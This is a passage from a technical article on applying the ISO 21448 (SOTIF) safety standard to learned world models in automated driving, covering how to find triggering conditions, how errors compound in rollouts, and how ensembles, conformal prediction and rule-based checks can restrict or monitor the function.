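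That result is too coarse for a model that already copes with most hidden pedestrians. The car may fail to slow down because the encoder did not detect the pedestrian, because the model's memory did not retain them, because the model underestimated the chance of their stepping out, or because the planner found a swerve that looked safe. Dark clothing might trigger one of these failures, and a long wait behind the van might trigger another. Finding conditions at this level of detail is the hard part of Clause 7. In a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that there is no mature, systematic method for finding them.

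### Ways of searching

The simplest method is to go through a catalogue of possible triggering conditions with people who know the system. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) did this for the emergency brake of a test robot with four laser scanners. Their catalogue runs from broad categories such as weather to specific entries such as "heavy snow". They added one entry at a time to an otherwise ideal scenario and discussed with developers which part of the system it would affect. Heavy snow could shorten the scanners' range so much that the robot brakes too late. In heavy fog, the scanners could register the droplets as an obstacle, and the robot would brake unnecessarily.

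Adding one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easy to identify, but it misses failures that occur only when two conditions are present together. The Zoox prediction error required both a speed above 40 mph and a car that edged out and then stopped. A catalogue of 50 conditions contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, too many for a group of experts to discuss.

Software can generate the combinations. Wan's tool generates them from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how scenarios, insufficiencies and dangerous manoeuvres are related. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours and lists the road and weather parameters that stress each one most. Developers could also use the taxonomy to label fleet recordings and find missing combinations, though this remains future work. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate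 Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that writes scene layouts as structured text and runs them in the Unity game engine. The system flags a layout as an area 3 scenario when the navigation software violates a safety limit.

All three can find only conditions that their vocabulary can express. A layout made of objects on a grid can represent a narrow passage or a hidden area, but not an unusual reflection on the van's windows. After a layout is flagged, somebody still has to work out which of its features caused the failure to identify the triggering condition.

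System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how the parts of a system control each other. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied it to a driverless car that comes too close to a pedestrian. After naming the hazard, they drew the control structure and checked each command against a list of guide words: not given, wrongly given, too early or late, too long or short. They identified 14 unsafe commands. For each, they described how it could arise, and then which circumstances on the road could cause that.

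STPA is good at finding timing and interaction errors that a catalogue of weather conditions would miss, but the analyst must already know the hazards. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if the analyst forgets a hazardous behaviour, the analysis also misses every unsafe command and triggering condition that depends on it. They also criticise the STPA example in ISO 21448 for listing causal factors without describing full scenarios, which may restrict the search to insufficiencies that are already known. For a world model, STPA can identify "braking command too late" as an unsafe command, but the analyst still has to hypothesise what inside the network could cause it.

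Searching driving data for triggering conditions reduces the reliance on imagination. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, to model how known conditions affect a laser scanner. A statistical test then selects recorded scenes for experts to examine. The experts identify new conditions in those scenes, add them to the network and run the test again.

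For a world model, the equivalent is to replay recordings and collect events to which the model had assigned a low probability. One such event is not evidence of an error, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Only a group of similar scenes indicates a weakness, for example if pedestrians step into the road more often than the model predicted. Recordings also show only what followed the action the car took, so they contain no evidence about what would have followed a swerve that the planner rejected or that a later planner might choose.

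### Testing a target in rain and at a distance

After identifying a candidate condition, an analyst measures whether the function still performs well enough under it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) shows how much data this takes for detectors that find cars in laser scans. Each detector consists of four separately trained networks. The system can reject a detection when the networks' estimates of the car's position disagree or their confidence that the car exists is low. The performance target limits the average share of wrong detections among those that remain.

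Patel and Jung used two public datasets, with 3,769 frames from KITTI and 6,019 from nuScenes. They chose a rejection threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, so that the target held there with 95% confidence. They then applied the same threshold under another condition, such as rain, and recorded whether the target was met, the target was missed, or the result was inconclusive. They compared near with far objects, clear weather with rain, and one dataset and its detector with the other.

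When Patel and Jung counted each recorded nuScenes sequence as one piece of evidence, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive. All five showed that the target was met, but at a limit of 10% wrong detections, which the study used only for exploration. Counting each frame separately makes 168 tests conclusive, but successive frames are not independent evidence, because they are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position.

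The reason is simple arithmetic. Even if no wrong detection occurs at all, showing that a limit $\alpha$ holds with error probability $\delta$ takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent sequences. For a limit of 1%, that means 299 sequences to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, because the test uses a stricter error probability of 2.5%. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, of which 24 are daytime recordings in rain.

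The frame-based results are weaker evidence, but they show that a condition can make detections worse without lowering a common score. With a threshold chosen in clear weather to meet the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain. AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty estimate separates correct from wrong detections, improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. Where a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector can satisfy a limit on false alarms by reporting very little, so Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

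The study concerns detection rather than prediction. It calls rain and distance "potential" triggering conditions because it did not show that either leads to hazardous behaviour. Its arithmetic still applies to a world model. Showing that a model meets the limit derived in the van example, one failure in 2,000 encounters with hidden pedestrians, would take about 6,000 independent, failure-free encounters under each condition.

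### Why a run of errors matters more than one

An error rate does not show whether the errors are dangerous. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of sensor noise in a driving model, notes that two disturbances can cause the same average error in the planned path but carry different risks, because one causes severe errors more often. The timing of errors matters at least as much, and the clearest treatment of it is still *STEAM & MoSAFE*, which extends the SOTIF hazard model from single errors to sequences of errors.

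Its main example is a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes gently for a stationary vehicle ahead. The manoeuvre takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten per second. If the detector misses the vehicle in one frame, braking stops for a tenth of a second and the car compensates by braking slightly harder afterwards. A calculation shows that the car can always compensate if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames. With 19 or more misses, the outcome depends on when they occur. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to an impact at 6 m/s, and so do two interruptions at other moments that last 4 seconds in total.

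The study also tested a complete driving system in a detailed simulator, using a manoeuvre that took 56 frames. It deleted the vehicle ahead from a set number of consecutive frames and repeated each test 100 times. With 23 missing frames, there were no collisions. With 24, the car crashed in 17% of the tests, and with 27 it crashed in all of them. The calculation had predicted that up to 16 missing frames would be safe. This was cautious because it assumed the car would accelerate at full power whenever the vehicle ahead disappeared.

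Detectors with the same average miss rate can differ widely in how often they miss many frames during a single approach. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of frames. The first misses frames at random, so the chance that it misses 24 or more frames in a 56-frame approach is less than one in a billion. The second misses frames in blocks of 30, with one block in every 300 frames, so it misses at least 24 frames in about one approach in eight.

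World models are prone to errors of the second kind because they compute each internal state from the one before. If a world model drops a hidden pedestrian from its state, it has no information with which to recover them until they reappear, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may still detect them in the next.

### Losing a hidden pedestrian

Suppose that the model has a 1% chance at each step of losing a pedestrian who is out of sight, and that a lost pedestrian stays lost. The chance of losing them within 30 steps, or three seconds at ten steps per second, is

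$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

At ten steps per second, a world model that retains 99% of hidden pedestrians in a test of single steps has a 52% chance of losing a pedestrian during a slow, 7.2-second approach to a van. To fail in at most one of 2,000 three-second encounters, the model may lose a pedestrian in only about one step in 60,000.

In *World Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show a related failure in which two parked cars disappear from one frame to the next in a driving video generated by the model DriveDreamer. The researchers also found similar inconsistencies in most of the generative world models of the time. In a latent model, the same loss would not be visible. It is unknown how often this happens on the road. Wang and colleagues found studies that test the memory of world models, but none that measured lasting memory errors in a deployed system.

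The calculation applies the same 1% to every step. Real losses probably depend on circumstances, and Clause 7 is meant to find those circumstances. An analyst could vary how long the pedestrian stays hidden, how many other people are nearby, and whether a cyclist passes in front of the van in the meantime. If the losses cluster in the scenes with a cyclist, the cyclist is a triggering condition in the ordinary sense.

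### Small errors that grow

In a rollout, an early error affects every later prediction. In a simple model, each step adds a new error $\varepsilon$ in the same direction and multiplies the existing error by a factor $g$. After $n$ steps, the error is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}$$

If each step adds 1 cm of error and the existing error does not grow ($g = 1$, where the formula reduces to $n\varepsilon$), a prediction is off by 30 cm after 30 steps. If the existing error also grows by 10% at each step, the prediction is off by 1.64 m, which is enough to show a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian in front of the bumper. The error after one step is 1 cm in both cases, so a one-step test cannot distinguish them.

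How quickly a prediction error grows depends on the scene. On an empty motorway, a car predicted 10 cm too far forward will stay about that far off. Where two cars are merging, the same 10 cm may change which one goes first, and the two possible futures then diverge quickly. Scenes in which a small difference changes the order of events are therefore good candidates for triggering conditions. Developers can find them by making tiny changes to the starting positions and measuring how far the rollouts diverge. A catalogue of weather and road types will not list them. The model is in error if it predicts only one order of events when both are possible, but divergence alone isn't an error, since real traffic is just as sensitive in such scenes.

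Experiments suggest that the accuracy of one-step predictions is a poor guide to how well a system controls its task. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the two did not necessarily correlate, and others in which accuracy varied across situations. These experiments measured task performance, mostly outside driving, so they show that these problems can occur but not how often they cause hazards on the road.

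### Several possible futures

A model trained to predict a single position tends to predict the average of the possible positions, as when it places the pedestrian 6 cm from the van. A model that outputs probabilities avoids this error but can make others.

Even if the model's probabilities are perfect, the planner can miss a hazard because it samples a limited number of futures. If a pedestrian steps into the road in 2% of futures and the planner samples 20 rollouts, the chance that none of them shows the pedestrian in the road is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. The planner would need 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

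Another arises when a model predicts road users separately. Two cars approach a narrow gap from opposite sides, and one will let the other through. If each is equally likely to go first, a model that treats them as independent gives a 25% probability that both go and 25% that both wait. Neither happens in this example, although the forecast for each car on its own is correct. A planner using the model might brake for a crash that would not happen, or try to drive through the gap because the model predicts that both cars will wait.

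The triggering condition here is a situation with more than one likely outcome, usually because people are about to make a decision. Analysts can name many such situations, including junctions, merges and crossings. Zeng and colleagues simulated two cars at a T-junction, each controlled by its own copy of the driving model MILE, and searched for critical starting positions. In one case the cars collided after 3.2 seconds. The researchers attribute such failures to world models incorrectly predicting what others intend in rare situations.

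The collision alone does not establish that cause. Wang and colleagues propose assigning a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and point out that investigators cannot identify that stage from a crash alone. They would need records of what each copy of MILE perceived, what it predicted and which alternatives it had. Without these records, an analyst can list the T-junction as a hazardous scenario but cannot say which insufficiency it exposed.

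### The best plan looks better than it is

A planner that picks the action with the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. Each score is right on average, but the highest of them is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_{100})\right] \approx 2.5\,s$$

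The top-scoring plan looks about 1.5 $s$ better than it is when the search covers 10 plans and about 3.2 $s$ better when it covers 1,000, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate.

Suppose a planner considers 100 plans, all of which would pass a pedestrian at 0.6 m. The planner requires at least 1 m, and the model's error in predicting this distance has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A plan picked at random would wrongly appear to meet the requirement 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 90%. If one does, the planner will select a plan that it should have rejected, even though the model is unbiased and rarely wrong by more than 40 cm.

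The assumptions exaggerate the effect in some respects. Real plans are not equally good, and if one is far better than the rest, the planner will usually choose it because it is better. Similar plans also share similar errors, so 100 variations of the same swerve offer fewer than 100 chances of a lucky score. But assuming equally large errors for all plans understates the effect, because a model trained on ordinary driving will predict gentle braking more accurately than a late swerve. If 90 equally good braking plans have an error of 0.1 m and 10 equally good swerves an error of 0.5 m, the best-scoring braking plan will look about 0.25 m better than it is and the best-scoring swerve about 0.77 m better. The planner will therefore tend to pick a swerve, which the model predicts less accurately.

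Wang and colleagues cite several studies of this effect in systems that learned from a fixed set of recordings and then planned actions those recordings did not cover. In one study, the model's uncertainty estimates were not reliable enough to prevent the effect. The evidence comes from the environments in those studies, and Wang and colleagues caution that it does not prove that the world model causes every failure of such a system.

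Ordinary tests are likely to miss the bias because the model's average error is close to zero on recorded actions or randomly chosen plans. To detect it, developers have to let the planner choose a plan, carry out that plan in an independent simulation or on a test track, and compare the result with the model's prediction.

### Whether the search counts as a trigger

This last failure is hard to fit into the hazard model in ISO 21448. Triggering conditions are part of the scenario, which includes roads, weather and other road users, but the planner's search happens inside the vehicle. With the same van, pedestrian and light, a planner that compares 10 plans might brake while one that compares 1,000 might swerve. The scenario is the same in both cases, so one could object that there is no triggering condition to record and that Clause 7 misses the failure.

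The objection is right that the search is not a triggering condition, but the analysis can still cover the failure. The hazard model treats weaknesses inside the vehicle separately, as functional insufficiencies, and ISO includes any performance insufficiency in the implementation of an electronic element in this category. The tendency to choose actions with overestimated outcomes can be recorded there. Its triggering conditions are the scenarios that expose it, such as a road where several plans have similar scores and one of them involves a manoeuvre that was rare in the training data. The van with a narrow gap beside it is therefore a triggering condition for the planner with 1,000 plans but not for the planner with 10, just as fog can be a triggering condition for a camera but not for a radar.

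*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* has already applied Clause 7 to a planner that solves an optimisation problem in real time. It treats the planner as an element in its own right and lists its insufficiencies and triggering conditions. However, the analysis assumes that the planner receives a reliable prediction of every object for the next six seconds, with the uncertainty expressed as ranges.

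That assumption is reasonable for a component that could go into many different vehicles, but it would conceal the failure described here. One team could analyse the planner as if the world model's predictions were reliable, while another tested the world model on typical actions and found it accurate. Both analyses would be sound, but they would miss what happens when the planner's search leads it to actions whose outcomes the world model predicts wrongly. Somebody has to analyse the two elements together, because the insufficiency arises from their combination.

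Wang and colleagues' rule helps to decide where to record it. If the prediction was overoptimistic and carried no warning, the earliest error is in the prediction. If the prediction was marked as uncertain and the planner did not take this into account, the earliest error is in the planning. The first case would call for better training data, and the second for a more cautious planner.

Triggering conditions depend on how the planner searches, so a list of them can become outdated when developers double the number of candidate plans, even if the world model stays the same.

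### When nobody can name the condition

Some failures are caused by something in the scene that nobody can describe in words. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives the example of a detector that misses an object because of its surroundings, a particular pattern of noise, or the general look of the image. To prove which feature was responsible, engineers would need a second image that differed only in that feature, which may be impossible to produce. The paper concludes that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary.

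Its alternative is to divide the operating conditions into categories, estimate the rate of dangerous error sequences in each from test data, and weight the results by how often each category occurs:

$$\lambda_{\text{error}} = \sum_{k} P(\text{error sequence} \mid k)\,\lambda_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is how often the vehicle encounters category $k$, for instance per kilometre. Computing the total doesn't require knowing why the errors occur. If the test data are representative, unidentified conditions appear in them as often as on the road, so the total includes the errors they cause.

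This works for measuring the risk, provided that the mix of scenes within each category stays the same. Suppose that in the category "parked vans in daylight", the model fails in half of the scenes with some unknown feature, and 1% of scenes have this feature. The measured failure rate is 0.5%. If the operator expands to a city where 10% of scenes have the feature, the rate rises to 5%, though the category and its label stay the same. Finer categories reduce this danger but need more data. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 categories. Showing that each category separately meets a 1% limit would take over 300,000 independent sequences, by the same calculation that showed the nuScenes data to be insufficient.

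The approach is less useful for correcting the function, because developers can't collect more examples of a condition they can't recognise, or keep the vehicle away from it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* acknowledges that knowing the cause may help to correct an insufficiency and lead to a stronger safety case. A monitor that detects when the model is uncertain could offer some protection against unidentified conditions, if its warnings are reliable.

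ISO's definition requires a specific condition, but the condition doesn't need a name. Developers could collect the recordings in which the model failed, group those that produce similar internal states, and treat the group itself as the condition. To check that the group isn't a coincidence, they would select new recordings by the same rule, without looking at the model's results, and test whether the model fails on them more often than on other recordings. If it does, they can test the condition and find more examples of it, even if no one can describe it in words.

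Some failures have no triggering condition in the scene. A planner that samples 20 possible futures may miss the pedestrian in all of them on one run, then sample 20 others and brake on another run of the identical scene. Since nothing in the scene explains the difference, developers can only run it many times and report how often the car fails to slow down. A single successful run is weak evidence, because a system that fails in 1% of runs has a 99% chance of passing any one of them.

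## Correcting or restricting the function

Once developers know a triggering condition, Clause 8 of ISO 21448 gives them three main options: modify the system, restrict the function or hand over control.

### Change, restrict or hand over

In the example of the parked van, the world model might forget any pedestrian who stays hidden for more than four seconds. The most direct correction is to retrain it on more recordings in which pedestrians stay hidden for longer than that. Retraining addresses the insufficiency without restricting where the car can drive, but it can make previously safe behaviour unsafe.

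Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tried such a correction in the CARLA simulator. Their car, which planned with a world model, initially hit pedestrians 8.8 times per 100 km. Only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions they analysed in the training data involved a pedestrian. They added 6.5 million time steps of driving, including scenes in which pedestrians step into the car's path, and retrained the system. The pedestrian collision rate fell to 5.5 per 100 km, but the share of drives that ended because the car got stuck rose from 6.6% to 11.0%. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of all road users, so the experiment does not cover perception errors.

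A restriction is quicker, and developers can impose it before they understand the error. Zoox did this when it kept its robotaxis off faster roads. But the car must recognise the restricted condition in advance. It can measure its speed, and a map can show which streets have roadside parking, but nothing shows how long a pedestrian will wait behind a van. Developers would have to exclude all streets with parked vans or lower the speed there. They could also restrict the planner, for instance by removing late swerves from its candidate plans if the world model predicts them badly. The car would then lose a manoeuvre that is occasionally the only way to avoid a crash.

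Handing over control requires a fallback. ISO's definition allows either the driver or the automation to respond after detecting an insufficiency, by continuing to drive or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. One of ISO's examples is a sensor blocked by ice. Handover suits conditions that develop slowly, like thickening fog. Near the van, the car has 2.4 seconds between when it last detects the pedestrian and when it passes the last point at which it can stop, which leaves little time for a driver who has been looking elsewhere. Handover also depends on detecting the problem, and a model that no longer represents the pedestrian produces no sign that anything is wrong.

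### A noise limit for each scenario

The June 2026 study *When and How Severely* shows how developers might use measurements to set a restriction. It tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. The model is a related kind of planner, not a world model that compares the outcomes of different actions.

The study altered each of 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways, giving 15,968 tests: random image noise at four levels, fog at two densities, darkening, and brightening. For each type of scenario, the noise limit is the highest tested level $\sigma$ at which the average path error stays less than 15% above its value on clean images. For all clips combined, the limit is 50.

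The second measurement concerns severity. The study sorted the 5,443 tests in which the disturbance changed the model's written explanation into six bands by how far the planned path moved, and counted the top two as severe. In those two bands, the deviation aggregated over the path's 64 points averages 76 m and 124 m.

| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit (95% interval) | Severe share when the explanation changed |
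|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |
| Edging right past an obstacle | 7 | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% |

At stop signals, the model tolerates more noise than when keeping its lane, but its failures are more often severe. A traffic light remains visible in a noisy image, but if the model misjudges it, the car drives on instead of stopping. The study therefore proposes that a scenario pass only if the noise is within one limit and the share of failures that are severe is within another. It does not specify the second limit.

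The numbers are not ready for use in a safety case. The highest noise level tested was 70, so four of the limits may be too low, and the intervals are wide. A relative error budget also allows more additional error in scenarios where the model is already less accurate, with 37 cm at stop signals compared with 20 cm in lane keeping. The severe share pools all eight disturbances, including fog and noise above the limit, so it does not measure failures inside the permitted range. Because the tests used recordings, nobody knows which deviations would have caused a collision.

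For a world model, developers could raise the noise until the planner stops slowing down for hidden pedestrians, then use that point to set the limit. The limit would then be based on a decision instead of an average error. The car would have to measure the noise while driving to stay within it.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

To estimate where a world model lacks knowledge, developers can train several copies that differ only in their random starting values and in the selection or order of their training data. The copies should agree where data were plentiful and diverge where they were scarce. With $M$ copies, where copy $m$ predicts the state $\hat z_k^{(m)}$ at step $k$ and $\bar z_k$ is the mean prediction, their disagreement is

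$$u_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat z_k^{(m)} - \bar z_k \right\rVert^2$$

If five copies of the world model each estimate a 2% chance that the hidden pedestrian will step out, the uncertainty is in the event itself. Estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% would mean that the copies have not learned how pedestrians behave there.

*Mimir* (2025) objects to using ensembles for driving plans because running several models takes a lot of computation. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead draws 128 candidate paths from a single model. Taking their spread into account raised the driving score in closed-loop simulation by 1.7%. But this spread mainly reflects the range of futures the model predicts, and may be small where it has learned something wrong.

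The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three copies of a world model for a simulated robot that pushes a block, and made the floor slippery during a run. The physical prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal value, but disagreement among the copies fell to 0.77 times its normal value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%.

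To find the reason, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images in the model's input with the current one, removing all information about how the block was moving. The error hardly changed, so the model had not been using that information. All the training data came from one set of friction conditions, so the model could make its predictions without inferring friction from motion. Since every copy of the model ignored the same evidence, nothing caused their predictions to differ, and Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help. The experiment used only one task and three lightly trained copies, but a driving model trained only on dry roads could have the same weakness on ice.

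In the van example, the benefit of using five copies of a model depends on whether they fail for the same reason. A model with a 1% chance of losing a hidden pedestrian at each step loses 26% of them within three seconds. If five copies failed independently, all five would lose the same pedestrian in only 0.12% of cases, which is still above the limit of one in 2,000 (0.05%). If they all fail for the same reason, such as a lack of long waits in the training data, the figure remains 26%, and in those cases all the copies agree that the road is empty.

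### Penalties on risky plans

A planner can use disagreement to avoid plans whose outcomes the model cannot predict well, which also counters its tendency to exploit the model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple scoring rule for a sequence of actions $a$:

$$J(a) = \sum_{k} \gamma^k\left(r_k - \lambda_c c_k - \lambda_u u_k\right)$$

Here $r_k$ is the predicted reward, $c_k$ is the predicted safety cost and $u_k$ is the disagreement. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ weight the penalties for safety cost and disagreement. The example code sets $\lambda_c = 5$ and $\lambda_u = 1$, but developers have to choose their own values because a unit of disagreement does not correspond to any fixed amount of danger.

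The rule has the same weaknesses as the estimate it relies on. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the penalty would have shrunk as the predictions got worse. Even under normal conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error fell from 0.56 after one step of a rollout to 0.22 after 15, and planners depend on rollouts. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a planner with a three-member ensemble steered a simulated robot around obstacles and collided in 38% of episodes, compared with 12–18% for planners with a single model, even though the ensemble's prediction error was lower than that of two of the three single models.

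An alternative is to penalise predicted danger directly. Qu and colleagues trained part of their world model to estimate $\rho_k$, the probability that a collision has occurred by step $k$, and subtracted its average over the $H = 16$ steps of the plan from the predicted return $G(a)$:

$$J(a) = G(a) - \frac{W}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\rho_k(a), \qquad W = 50$$

Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model can wrongly learn from driving data that braking makes a collision more likely. Qu and colleagues corrected this by penalising the model during training whenever it rated a plan as more dangerous with extra braking than without.

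In 228 simulated drives, adding the collision penalty reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km and raised the driving score from 0.62 to 0.70. The car did not get stuck more often. After both systems had received the additional pedestrian data, the planner had 5.5 pedestrian collisions per 100 km, while a policy trained on the same data with DreamerV3, which learns from imagined rollouts, had 1.1 at a similar driving score.

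The penalty is weak when the risk is small but real. A 2% chance of hitting the hidden pedestrian lowers a plan's score by at most one point. In two examples that Qu and colleagues analyse, the chosen plans scored 48.5 and 34.9. If slowing down lowered the predicted return by more than one point, the planner would drive on.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor compares the current input with the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by how much the data normally vary in that direction:

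$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the encoded input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the encoded training data. The car slows down or hands over control when $D$ exceeds a threshold.

This monitor can catch a strange vehicle or unusual weather, but not a familiar-looking scene that develops in an unfamiliar way. For example, Khan and Šiljak note that a change in friction leaves the image unchanged. A pedestrian walking behind a van is also an ordinary sight, so the monitor would not raise an alert if the model dropped the pedestrian from its predictions.

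Comparing each prediction with what the sensors record a moment later is better at detecting changed physics. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the error measured this way doubled on the slippery floor. But in the van example, the comparison reveals the error too late, because the prediction of an empty road matches the sensor data until the pedestrian steps out.

False alarms limit how sensitive any monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number, but by less than it would if the errors were independent, because successive images are similar. Waiting for several alarms also delays the response.

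A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a safety filter that becomes stricter as the driving policy's confidence falls. In preliminary tests with a small racing car, it matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter inside the operational design domain and the safety of the strictest one outside it. But if the policy is confident and wrong, the filter will be too lenient.

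### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee. Developers collect $K$ recordings that the model did not train on and calculate a score $R^{(i)}$ for each, such as the distance between the predicted and actual position of a pedestrian. They then choose a permitted miss rate $\delta$ and set

$$C = \text{the } \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(K)}$$

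The prediction set contains every position within distance $C$ of the predicted one. For a new case with score $R^{(0)}$,

$$P\left(R^{(0)} \le C\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

With 199 recordings and a miss rate of 10%, $C$ is the 180th smallest error. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model gets a larger set. It requires the $K+1$ scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy this, but successive images from one drive generally don't.

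A prediction set can meet the usual target of 90% and still leave out every hidden pedestrian who steps into the road. If 98% of pedestrians stay behind the van and the model predicts that all of them will, a very small set around the van meets the target but omits the 2% who step out. To guarantee at most one miss in 2,000 encounters with people who step out, developers would need at least 1,999 recordings of such encounters. If they calibrate on all hidden pedestrians instead, the permitted miss rate falls to one in 100,000, because only 2% step out, and they need 99,999 recordings.

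The guarantee also fails when traffic changes. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) scores each trajectory by its largest scaled error, which avoids treating successive moments as independent. Its robust version of the method enlarges the set by a margin $\Delta(r)$, where $r$ is the largest expected difference between the old and new distributions of these scores. In simulations with two other road users and a target of 90%, sets calibrated under the old conditions led to frequent safety violations when the car planned only once. Replanning at every step prevented many of them, and the robust sets maintained the target in all ten changed environments.

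However, developers need data from the new conditions or similar ones to estimate $r$. The car can also change the conditions itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that other road users react to a car that plans with conformal sets, which alters the data the guarantee depends on. For example, if the car leaves more room beside parked vans, pedestrians may step out more readily. Large sets can also leave the planner without any permitted path.

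### A rule-based check on the final command

A separate module can check the command the car is about to carry out, rather than the model's predictions. Many such checks build on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This method uses the vehicles' states, response times and braking limits to calculate safe distances (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026).

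Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added five rules to a trained driving network without changing the network. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Several of them rest on the highest speed from which the car can stop within a distance $d$ at a deceleration $a$:

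$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2ad}$$

If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with the closest permitted one. Engineers can trace each correction to a rule, which helps in a safety case.

On 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards, the module reduced the share of routes with a pedestrian collision from 6.3% to 3.0% and raised the share of successful routes from 70.7% to 81.3%. But infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts increased by 5 to 8 percentage points. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the driving score fell from 90.2 to 86.7.

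Other papers report similar drawbacks of caution. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are deliberately conservative, so they mark many situations as unsafe even though a collision could be avoided. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a correction layer that rewards progress along the route. Removing that reward reduced collisions on 36 routes from 10 to 2, but it also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15.

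The more serious weakness is in the check's inputs. The module of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues uses object detections and a planned path from the same network it is supposed to check. Wang and colleagues call the general problem common-mode failure, which arises when components share representations and data. Radar adds some independence and helped the module stop for a painted wall that the network had treated as open road. But if neither the network nor the radar detects a hazard, no rule applies. A pedestrian behind a van is hidden from the camera and probably from the radar too, so a rule about detected pedestrians offers no protection once the car has lost track of the person.

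### Missed pedestrians and needless braking

The trade between missed hazards and unnecessary braking can be calculated for the van. Of every 10,000 hidden pedestrians, 200 step out and 9,800 stay. The planner combines the predicted risk and the ensemble's disagreement into a warning score, and slows from 40 to 33 km/h when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the average for people who step out is two standard deviations higher. These figures are invented. With the threshold $t$ measured in standard deviations above the average for people who stay, and $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

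$$\text{missed} = 200\,\Phi(t-2), \qquad \text{needless} = 9{,}800\,\bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr)$$

| Threshold $t$ | Pedestrians missed | Needless slow-downs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 223 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,555 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 4,900 |
| −1.29 | 0.1 | about 8,800 |

Only the last row meets the limit of one failure in 2,000 encounters. In that row, the car slows for 90% of the people who would have stayed where they were, so it might as well slow for everyone. Each slow-down adds about 0.8 seconds over the 40 m approach, or roughly two hours in total for all 10,000 pedestrians.

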